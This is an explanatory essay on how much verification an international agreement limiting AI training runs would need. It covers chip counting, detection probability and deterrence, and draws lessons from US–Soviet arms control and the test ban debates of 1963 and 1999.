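# How much verification an AI agreement needs: detection probability, deterrence and the standard of adequacy

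## What is verification, and what would an AI agreement ask it to show?

Verification means finding out whether the parties to an international agreement are keeping it. It has been a central part of arms control since the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their nuclear forces in the early 1970s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does similar work in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. No verification system catches every violation, so governments that sign an agreement have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. American politicians and officials in particular have argued over that decision for half a century.

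Governments that wanted to limit advanced AI development would face the same decision, but it would be harder because nobody has yet run such an agreement, so there is no record of violations to learn from.

### From monitoring to enforcement

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing, and verification means using that information to judge whether the party is complying. Political leaders still have to decide whether to call the party a violator. If they do, someone may have to enforce the agreement, for example with sanctions or a threat to withdraw.

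A dispute from the 1980s shows how far apart these things can lie. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union only very limited missile defences. It also required them to build large early-warning radars on the edge of their territory, facing outward, since a radar in the interior could help to guide interceptors across the whole country. In the early 1980s American monitoring turned up such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Verification was the easy part, as the radar was not on the edge of the country and did not face outward. (The Soviet Union replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered a definition of "periphery" that would have covered the site.)

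The significance of the violation was harder to judge. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, question its military significance, because the radar was unsuited to managing a missile defence and could not have contributed much to one. But the violation raised doubts about Soviet conduct under other agreements, and the Reagan administration made a political decision to pursue it with full force. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation and returned to compliance, though no outside authority made it do so. The US–Soviet treaties never set up such an authority, so each side judged the other's compliance for itself and took its complaints to a joint commission.

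The IAEA separates verification from enforcement. Its inspectors verify, and it refers apparent violations to states for enforcement, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) keep the same separation for AI, but point out that some hardware would blur it. For example, a chip with a tamper-proof lock against prohibited work both verifies compliance and enforces it.

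A state can monitor another with or without its help. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote intelligence, which need no help from the other side. Satellites already photograph missile silos, and they could also photograph the cooling equipment of a data centre. On-site inspection needs consent, as when foreign inspectors walk through a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start such inspections immediately if they gave each other access.

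Detection probability is the chance that the other side notices a violation of a stated size within a stated time. If inspectors visit 20 of a country's 100 data centres each year, chosen at random, and always recognise cheating when they see it, they have a 20 per cent chance each year of catching a single cheating site. The false-alarm rate is how often monitoring signals a violation when there is none, as when an analyst mistakes the power draw of a weather simulation for that of a secret AI project. Timeliness is whether detection comes early enough for the other side to respond usefully. The other side has time to protest if it discovers a banned project in the second week, but may have none once the developer has finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

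The words "of a stated size" matter because a detection probability is of little use to a government unless it specifies the size of the violation and the deadline for detecting it. Podvig and Woolf explain that the United States and the Soviet Union did not seek a perfect system, but one that would detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. These were violations large enough to change the balance of power if nobody answered them. The two countries would still complain about smaller violations when they found them, as with Krasnoyarsk, but they did not design the system around them.

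### A reference agreement

To make these terms concrete, suppose that the United States and China each promise to declare any AI training run above a set amount of computing, whether a government agency or a private company carries it out, and to ban undeclared runs above that amount. We will call this the reference agreement. Training is the stage at which a developer builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. The computing power used to train or run AI systems is called compute, so the set amount is a compute threshold.

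The declaration would come before the run starts. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes such a scheme, in which developers notify their government or an international body, and companies that rent out computing power check for the notice before granting access.

The reference agreement allows anyone to train a model of any size, provided they declare it. Some published proposals are much stricter. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps in training) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which would put it over their limit.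 They also acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. The reference agreement leaves its own threshold open.

No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. In late November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The United States and China agreed during 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither understanding limits training runs or requires anyone to declare them.

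### Why proposals count chips

The case for counting chips starts with arithmetic. A training run is a number of operations, and a chip can perform only so many per second. Take a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the figure for Nvidia's H100, and suppose that the developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice. A thousand such chips then perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. (Analysts convert mixed stocks of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power, so that they can do this sum for any data centre.)

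A verifier who knows how many chips a data centre holds, and how long it has held them, can work out an upper limit on the training that could have been done there. The operator can then list its jobs and let the verifier check them, to show that too few chip-hours remain for a secret training run. Researchers call this compute accounting.

Baker and colleagues explain why accounting for electricity or algorithms would work less well than accounting for chips. Electricity has many other uses, and a verifier would have to pry into all of them. Algorithms and data take up so little physical space that nobody could find every copy. Chips are specialised, and bulky in the quantities that matter. They are also hard to do without, since the compute behind frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory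 Board.

Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of eight proposals, that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with these chips, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines for the finest circuits. A verifier can count chips as they leave the factory and track them from there. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many smaller sites, each of which could look ordinary.

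Compute is only a proxy for what governments care about, which is what the resulting AI can do. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at their threshold when an agreement takes effect will be more capable than one trained at it today, potentially much more. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold back a fixed level of capability indefinitely. A verifier might therefore establish that both sides had complied fully while dangerous AI was developed below the threshold. More inspection would not fix this, because the fault would be in the rule.

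### Declared and undeclared data centres

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that can be checked. The reference agreement yields two such claims: that operators use their declared data centres as stated, and that no significant undeclared data centres exist. A covert project (a secret AI development effort that breaks the agreement) would make one of these claims false, either by running a hidden job on declared chips or by using chips that inspectors never see.

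A declared data centre is at least a building that inspectors can enter. Its operator might still cheat by misdescribing a job, such as claiming to serve a chatbot while training a new model, or by running an extra job it hasn't declared. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a facility that both sides trust and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another check, in which the verifier keeps a timestamped record of all the traffic into and out of the data centre. The record consists of hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Changing the data would change the hash, so the verifier doesn't need to hold the data itself. It can later require the operator to show that its declared work matches the record.

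Experts disagree about how soon such methods could be ready for use between rivals. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on building verification into the hardware ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible. This disagreement is about engineering, so prototypes and testing should narrow it.

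None of it bears on a data centre that nobody has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the prevention of undeclared computing resources fully outside its scope, and reasonably so, since a perfect record of the traffic at one site is no evidence about the existence of another. To learn about undeclared sites the verifier has to account for the world's chips. (The world's, because a developer could also rent computing power in a third country that has signed nothing.)

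Koopmanschap and Barten treat new and existing chips as separate problems. They think the concentrated supply chain makes it feasible to keep newly made chips inside the monitored system. If that worked perfectly, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. But they expect this search to be the first thing to fail as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings, and there are many more of those to check. By their count, hundreds of thousands to millions of existing AI chips already have no known owner.

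A search that finds a hidden data centre proves a violation, but a search that finds nothing only reduces suspicion. Suppose a government begins with a 20 per cent suspicion that its rival has a hidden data centre of a given size, and its search would find such a site 80 per cent of the time. After an empty search, the suspicion should fall to about 5 per cent. A warier government that started at 50 per cent would still be at about 17 per cent. In general, with a starting suspicion *p* and a detection probability *d*, the remaining suspicion is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). If *p* is above zero, the remaining suspicion reaches zero only when *d* equals 1, and no real search has a detection probability of 1.

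Strict monitoring of declared sites cannot make up for weak detection of hidden ones. A rational cheater picks the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so, as Baker and colleagues argue, the detection probability of the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of secret runs in declared data centres but only 40 per cent of hidden data centres, the system's detection probability is about 40 per cent. A hidden site may cost more than the cheater wants to pay, which helps the verifier. But a cheater could also combine a small hidden site with a small secret run on declared chips, neither large enough to count as a violation alone. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the overall one.

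Governments that wait for proof that no covert project exists will therefore never sign, and those that do sign must decide how much confidence is enough. Baker and colleagues mention in a footnote that a verifier might consider 90 per cent credence enough, but they give the figure only as an example and do not argue for it. No measurement of chips or data centres could show that 90 per cent is the right threshold and 70 per cent is too low.

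## What is the difference between adequate and effective verification?

American governments have used two words to describe how much confidence in verification is enough. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, officials said verification had to be "adequate". The Reagan administration said it had to be "effective", and presented this as a stricter standard. A president needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, so officials had to explain to sceptical senators what each word meant.

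### Adequate verification under SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union led to agreements in 1972 and 1979. The 1972 agreements were the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, and each side monitored them with its own national technical means. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or conceal weapons from it. They never specified which activities would count as concealment.

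SALT II, the 1979 treaty, went a little further. It came with a simple database of each side's weapons. It also forbade the two sides to withhold telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight, when this would impede verification. In SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Allan Krass points out that the treaty still allowed encrypted telemetry in other cases, and gave only a poor criterion for telling the two apart. (The United States never ratified SALT II, so the rule had no legal force anyway.)

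Negotiators chose limits that satellites could verify. Dewey explains in *The Verification Issue* (1987) that they counted missile launchers instead of warheads because verifying the number of warheads would have required on-site inspection, which Moscow refused.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the standard of the time was that a treaty was adequately verifiable if the United States had high confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any risk to its security. The Carter administration claimed that SALT II met this standard. The White House's *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (October 1979) cited the Senate Intelligence Committee's findings in support, and added that without the treaty the Soviet Union would be free to conceal more.

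One senator mocked the standard of "adequate" verification by asking Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, about the adequacy of his fidelity to his wife. Brown replied that in both cases "it would depend upon the alternative offered". His joke also fairly described the administration's position, since the alternative to SALT II was a Soviet arsenal with no agreed limits and fewer restrictions on hiding it.

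Some supporters tied adequacy to deterrence. In *SALT II* (Mershon Center, 1979), a paper for a mock Senate hearing that June, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University called verification adequate when the chance of timely discovery was high enough to deter a significant violation. To build a new missile secretly, they argued, the Soviet Union would have to hide its development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing each stage, which they considered pessimistic, the chance of missing all four would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent.

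This calculation assumes that the four chances were independent, which they probably weren't, because a government that had learned to hide its tests from satellites would also be better at hiding its factories. And a cheater who only wanted more copies of an existing missile could skip development and testing. With only two stages to hide, the chance of escaping notice rises to 25 per cent on the same assumptions. But the paper was right that major weapons programmes are slow, so the United States would have had many chances to notice one. The two scholars put the minimum time from research to deployment at about ten years.

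### Effective verification and the INF Treaty

Reagan's officials objected that the 1970s standard ignored violations with no military value. According to the Congressional Research Service, they believed the Soviet Union had shown that it might break a treaty even when it gained no military advantage. The United States could still suffer politically if it let the Soviet Union violate agreements at will. They therefore wanted to detect militarily significant violations in time, as well as smaller ones that might call for a political response. A later addition to the American definition covered patterns of marginal violations. For example, one missile moved without the required notice may be a clerical error, but twenty in a year would suggest that a country is testing how much the other side will tolerate.

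Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, said that the United States would no longer confine itself to limits that satellites could check. It would first choose limits that mattered strategically, and then work out how to verify them. He also wanted fewer situations in which it was unclear whether the other side had broken the rules.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 became the leading example of this approach. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and was the first US treaty to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil, according to the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*. Inspectors could count the missiles, watch their destruction and return to former missile bases at short notice. Each side could also station inspectors permanently outside one missile assembly plant in the other's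 country.

This was much more access than SALT had allowed, but less than the United States had once sought. Dewey reports that in August 1987 the administration dropped its demand for continuous monitoring at a range of production, repair and storage sites, and limited short-notice inspections to a list of declared facilities.

Paul Nitze, who had led the American delegation when the INF talks began, defined effective verification in a speech in December 1987, kept in a file with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988). If the Soviet Union exceeded the limits in any militarily significant way, he said, the United States should be able "to detect such violations in time to respond as necessary". In 1988 testimony, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, he claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the INF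 Treaty met this standard.

Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against that, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors the same right on its own territory. But he argued, as a Carter official could have argued for SALT II, that a few hidden missiles would not matter. To keep up a militarily significant force, the Soviet Union would have to test the missiles, train crews to use them and maintain bases for them, and American monitors would notice.

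### The parts of Nitze's test

Nitze's definition gives a test with five parts. The violation has to be large enough to matter. The United States has to detect it, detect it in time, and be able to respond, and the response has to deny the other side the benefit of cheating. Nitze's speech only implies the last part, but the Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* lists it, along with the other side's record of compliance, among the considerations that determine whether verification is effective.

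*Size* is a matter of judgement, because analysts can calculate how many more targets the Soviet Union could hit with 50 extra missiles, but not whether those missiles would make Soviet leaders bolder in a crisis.

*Detection* is the most technical part, because it depends on factors such as how often satellites pass over and how many sites inspectors can enter. But monitors also need to know how many weapons there were at the start. In Dewey's hypothetical case, the Soviet Union accepts an American estimate of 440 SS-20 missile launchers when it really has 800. A treaty that halved the declared force would seem to leave 220 launchers, but the Soviet Union could keep 400. A total ban makes this easier, since any launcher seen afterwards is illegal.

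Even under the INF ban, Americans argued about how many missiles the Soviet Union had at the start. The Soviet Union declared 650 SS-20s. A *New York City Tribune* report of February 1988, in the same CIA file as Nitze's speech, cited unnamed sources who said the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate. The claim may have been wrong, but the report shows that a treaty's supporters and opponents can fight over what should be a technical number.

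*Time* is partly a technical question, because engineers can estimate how long a cheater would need to turn hidden missiles into a usable force and how long the other side would need to build a response. They are less able to predict how long a government will argue about the evidence before ordering that response.

*Ability to respond* depends on political will as well as factories and forces. The Congressional Research Service recalls that many American analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected their government to lack either the weapons or the will to respond to Soviet violations, so no amount of monitoring could have made a treaty acceptable to them.

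*Denial of benefit* is also a judgement, because it depends on what the benefit was. Extra American missiles might restore the military balance but still leave the impression that the Soviet Union could break treaties while they remained in force. Better satellites would improve detection and give the government some more time to respond, but they wouldn't settle how large a violation has to be to matter, or whether the government would act on what the satellites found.

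### Fifty hidden missiles

Suppose a treaty limits each of two countries to 1,000 long-range missiles, and one of them secretly keeps 50 more. The other country would have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering 50 hidden missiles, and a 95 per cent chance of discovering 200. Its military planners think that anything under 200 would leave the balance unchanged, because they have hundreds of warheads on submarines that the extra missiles can't reach. They could respond to a force of 200 within a year by adding warheads to existing missiles, and the cheater would need several years to build one. (All these numbers are invented.)

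The treaty meets the adequate standard. The country would probably miss the 50 missiles in any one year, but they are too few to matter, and it would almost certainly find a force large enough to matter in time to respond.

The treaty fails under the broader Reagan standard. Fifty missiles over the limit is a plain violation, and any government that knew of it would protest. But if the chance of detection is 30 per cent each year, independent from one year to the next, the violation has a 34 per cent chance of remaining undetected after three years. That risk is too high for a verifier that wants reliable warning of small violations.

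The treaty still passes Nitze's test, which covers only militarily significant violations. It fails only if the government also requires verification to detect violations that call for a political response.

The result also depends on the planners' judgment. If they decided that 50 extra missiles could give the other side an advantage in a crisis, the treaty would fail the adequate standard as well, even with the same satellites and missiles. It would probably also fail if the limit were 100 missiles instead of 1,000, because 50 more would increase the cheater's force by half.

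Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, made this last point more generally in 1961, arguing that inspection must increase as arsenals shrink because a given number of hidden weapons then matters more. In another chapter of *The politics of verification*, Krass objects that American demands for verification had grown since 1961 even though both arsenals had grown too. He thinks suspicion rises with the number of weapons and that disarmament would reduce it. This is a reasonable objection to Wiesner's forecast, which assumed constant distrust. But Wiesner was still right that, at any given level of distrust, smaller arsenals require more inspection.

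### Did the change of word change the standard?

Krass calls the change from "adequate" to "effective" verification "a semantic and symbolic device" that the Reagan administration used to set itself apart from its predecessors. He says the problem of deciding how much verification is enough remained the same.

He traces the dispute over the words to an older one about nuclear doctrine. Some Americans believed in assured destruction, the idea that nuclear weapons are mainly for deterring a nuclear attack. A country that can destroy its attacker after a first strike has little to fear from a few more enemy missiles, so believers in this doctrine could tolerate small undetected violations. Their opponents believed that even a modest lead in missiles could help a country deter or intimidate its rival. They thought a treaty had to prevent marginal advantages, and its verification had to be good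 enough to reveal them.

In his closing chapter, Krass argues that people often dispute verification when their underlying disagreement is this one about doctrine, and that they should argue about doctrine openly. He sides with the 1970s view. He thinks only a standard based on military significance can work in practice, because a government that treats every violation as equally serious will soon be overwhelmed by ambiguous evidence and accusations. By that standard, he judges SALT I and SALT II "more than adequately verifiable".

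Senator Barry Goldwater's position in 1979 fits Krass's account. *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, in Aviation Week & Space Technology, reported that Goldwater had decided SALT II was adequately verifiable but still intended to vote against it, so he evidently opposed the treaty for other reasons. One senator is not much evidence about the rest, and others had real doubts about whether the United States could monitor the treaty.

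Military significance is also harder to defend publicly than Krass would like, as one of his own examples shows. Some analysts who had proposed banning the production of material for nuclear weapons thought verification would be adequate if it had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Production of one per cent a year would hardly upset a balance between such large arsenals, but Krass calculates that it could supply at least 1,000 new weapons every year. Brown, the former defence secretary, said that a president who called this adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

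Critics of the SALT agreements had a stronger complaint, that "adequate" gave officials a way to excuse violations. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dewey argues that the relaxed standards of the 1970s rested on false assumptions that the mere possibility of detection would deter the Soviet Union, that any secret gains would be too small to matter, and that the joint US–Soviet commission would resolve complaints. The Soviet Union had developed a new missile, the SS-25, which he counts as a violation of SALT II, and had built the Krasnoyarsk radar, yet it had faced almost no political or military consequences.

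Another critique, *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, accused the Nixon and Carter administrations of tolerating Soviet violations and sometimes concealing them from Congress. But General John Chain, shortly before he became head of the Strategic Air Command, testified that the Soviets had complied with "the large majority of the treaties", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988).

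The critics were right that a government that wants to keep a treaty alive can call each violation insignificant, and nobody can prove it wrong until the violations add up to something serious. Looking for patterns of small violations is a sensible way to address this. But it is hard to see how "effective" verification would have fixed Dewey's main examples, because American monitoring had already found the missile and the radar. He wanted a firm response, which inspectors can't provide.

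The Reagan administration asked for more intrusive inspections and wanted them to detect small violations as well as large ones. But when it had to defend its own treaty, it went back to the standard of military significance. The Congressional Research Service likewise found adequate and effective verification "quite similar" in practice, especially when officials were asking the Senate to approve a treaty.

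### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 needed even more inspection than the INF Treaty. It limited long-range weapons without banning them, so whether a missile in plain view was legal depended on how many others there were. Inspectors could count the warheads on deployed missiles at short notice, visit suspect sites and continuously monitor plants that assembled mobile missiles. The two sides also exchanged tapes of their telemetry and agreed not to encrypt it, which closed the gap that SALT II had left.

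A decade later the United States and Russia signed the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions. Each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in cheating, because both planned to make the reductions anyway. He also said that the United States no longer sized its forces against Russia's, which meant that a Russian violation would not have called for an American build-up. START's inspections continued until 2009, but they could not verify the Moscow Treaty because the two governments had never agreed on which warheads to count.

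New START, which entered into force in February 2011, brought back agreed definitions and inspections in a simpler and cheaper form. According to the Congressional Research Service, the regime was lighter because the United States had been counting Russian missiles for 15 years and worried less about a hidden stock, and because Russia seemed to have less reason to cheat. In the first 11 months, American inspectors made 16 visits to Russian facilities, Russian inspectors made 17 to American ones, and the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications.

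Experts still disagreed about whether this was enough. In *New START Verification*, Thielmann (2010) argued that the treaty would allow the same high confidence as START, using more focused methods. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, called New START's verification "far less effective" than START's.

During the Senate's review in 2010, the Pentagon official James Miller testified that even large-scale Russian cheating would not affect American submarines at sea or bombers on alert, though he added that this did not make cheating acceptable (The Washington Times, 2010). Senator Jon Kyl had complained the previous October that Russia had violated the original START with a new multiple-warhead missile. Both men could have been right, because Miller was talking about whether cheating would change the military balance and Kyl about whether Russia kept its word.

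The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

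## Why did doubts about verification help defeat the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999?

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, however small. President Clinton signed it, but on 13 October 1999 the Senate refused to ratify it. One of the opponents' reasons was that Russia or China could cheat by setting off explosions too small to detect. Governments had already argued about this in 1963, when an earlier attempt at a complete ban failed.

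### Three inspections or seven

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists in 1963 could not always tell the two apart. The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of some suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. Early that year, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks about limits on AI, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

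This is clearly true of the Soviet number. Soviet officials said that existing seismic stations could already detect every test, so no inspections were needed. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that he had agreed to two or three only for the sake of an agreement, according to the notes to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). His negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin told the Americans that the offer was an effort to overcome "US internal difficulties", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*. Khrushchev also thought he was accepting an American proposal, because he believed that the US negotiator Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. He and his Soviet counterpart had talked without an interpreter, according to the Office of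 the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Seismology had more influence on the number of inspections the United States demanded. In March 1963 Secretary of State Dean Rusk testified that scientists had cut their estimate of Soviet earthquakes by more than half, and that this had allowed the United States to reduce its demand to seven inspections (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). But two days later the American delegate in Geneva called seven "a forward move to meet the Soviet position" (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting*, 1963). The better earthquake data explain why the United States could accept fewer inspections, but not why it stopped at seven.

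Washington had originally asked for 12 to 20 inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963) explained that this range came from a rule of inspecting a fifth of all suspicious tremors. There was no seismological reason to choose a fifth rather than a tenth. Officials also disagreed about how many suspicious tremors there were. The Joint Chiefs expected about 150 a year. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, put the number at about 60, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). William Foster, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, expected 40 or 50 and thought that American intelligence could explain as many as half of them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963). Inspecting a fifth would therefore have meant 30 inspections on the Joint Chiefs' figures, 12 on McNamara's and as few as four on Foster's.

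It was also doubtful that three or even seven inspections would prove much. To prove a violation, the United States had to detect the tremor, select it for inspection, draw the inspection area around the right spot and then find evidence there. Colonel Smith, an aide to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, multiplied the probabilities of these four steps in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18*. He found that five inspections a year would give a 1 in 100 chance of discovering a violation on fairly conservative assumptions, and that six would give a 3 in 100 chance on fairly liberal ones. At a White House meeting the same day, McNamara argued that between six and ten inspections would be enough to rule out a significant test.

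A more generous example shows how little the two governments' positions differed. Suppose that five of 60 suspicious tremors a year are really tests, and that inspectors choose tremors at random. When they pick a test, they have a 50 per cent chance of searching the right area and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance of finding evidence. Seven inspections would give about a 14 per cent chance of proving at least one violation, and three would give about 6 per cent. The two 50 per cent figures are invented, though the Joint Chiefs thought the proposed inspection areas would miss more than half of real test sites. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both chances.

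Some officials replied that the low odds did not matter, because secret underground tests could not change the military balance. Smith objected that if this was true, the United States did not need inspections at all, and the Soviet Union was right that the demand for them was political. He would have preferred an unpoliced moratorium, with the United States ready to resume testing, to a poorly inspected treaty that made Americans complacent.

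Rusk answered that inspections should deter cheating, and that any undetected cheating had to be too small to substantially affect the military balance. This was close to what officials in the 1970s would call adequate verification. The Joint Chiefs denied that the proposed treaty met the second condition. They argued that weapons designers could study most of the important scientific principles in tests below 3 kilotons, equivalent to 3,000 tonnes of TNT. They therefore wanted a treaty that banned only the tests the United States could detect. The reference agreement for AI is closer to this idea than to a complete test ban, because it does not restrict small training runs. But a test ban of this kind would have allowed both countries to keep developing weapons through small tests.

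The Americans wanted to settle how inspections would work before agreeing on how many there would be, while Tsarapkin wanted to settle the number first. He had complained in the 1950s that arguing about controls before agreeing on a ban was like arguing over how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. Krass, who retells this in a SIPRI chapter, has some sympathy with him, since a government can always find another detail to dispute. But Foster had a good reason to ask about procedure, because inspectors can learn little if the host keeps them away from the site.

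Before the final talks that year, Kennedy's adviser Wiesner proposed a compromise between the three inspections Khrushchev had offered and the seven the United States wanted. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he suggested accepting three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kurile Islands alone. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuriles and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets, and Wiesner thought his plan would deter cheating about as well as five inspections anywhere. But it could not help if Khrushchev objected to foreign inspectors in principle, and in July he withdrew even the offer of three. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Underground tests, the only ones for which the United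 States had wanted inspections, remained legal.

### Twelve days in October

The CTBT would have ended underground tests as well. To verify it, negotiators planned an International Monitoring System of 337 stations and laboratories. The stations record tremors, sound waves in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. Once the treaty is in force, members can also request on-site inspections, with no annual quota. An inspection goes ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agree.

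For two years Senate Democrats had pressed for a debate on the treaty, but Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused to take it up. Trent Lott, the majority leader, then offered a quick vote, and the Democrats accepted on 1 October 1999. They soon realised they would lose. The International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999) describes a last attempt by leaders of both parties to postpone the vote, most likely until 2001. Even John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, wanted to avoid a vote because of the message it could send abroad. But a group of hard-line Republicans refused to delay, according to the International Information Programs' *Senators Still Seek Way Out as CTBT Vote Nears* (1999). On the final day the Democrat Robert Byrd asked for 15 minutes to speak before a vote, and Lott objected,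 according to the Congressional Record (1999).

The treaty received 48 votes for and 51 against, 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it, and Senator Byrd voted "present", according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). The Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles nearly 80 years earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

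### Could anyone verify a ban on all tests?

The critics' case began with the size of explosion that the treaty's monitoring network could detect. Its designers had aimed to detect tests of about one kiloton anywhere in the world, if the tester did not try to hide them. American officials had suspected Russia of testing in 1997, after a seismic event near its Novaya Zemlya test site. Ten days before the vote, the Washington Post reported that the CIA had concluded it could not monitor low-level Russian tests precisely enough to ensure compliance. The report was damaging because the administration needed to convince undecided senators that American intelligence could make up for gaps in the international network.

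The administration replied that tests too small to detect would add little to an arsenal. Very small explosions can help designers check that a weapon is safe or study how its materials behave. But a country that wanted to field a new type of hydrogen bomb would probably need several larger tests, which monitors would likely notice. This argument was stronger than in 1963 because the detection threshold had fallen. The Joint Chiefs had worried about tests of up to 3 kilotons, and the planned network would have detected those unless the tester muffled them.

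The treaty's verification system did not satisfy senators who worried about what small tests could achieve over many years. Russia already had the results of hundreds of tests, so its designers might learn something from a small explosion that would be of little use to a country new to nuclear weapons. A newcomer would have more to learn, but would also be more likely to misjudge the size of the explosion and get caught.

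The CIA's difficulty was also a weaker argument against the treaty than it looked, because American intelligence would have to watch Russian test sites whether or not the Senate ratified it, and ratification would eventually have added the right to request inspections. Critics could answer that missing a test would have different consequences under the treaty, because the United States could no longer resume its own tests whenever it chose. A president would first have to withdraw, perhaps on evidence that other governments doubted.

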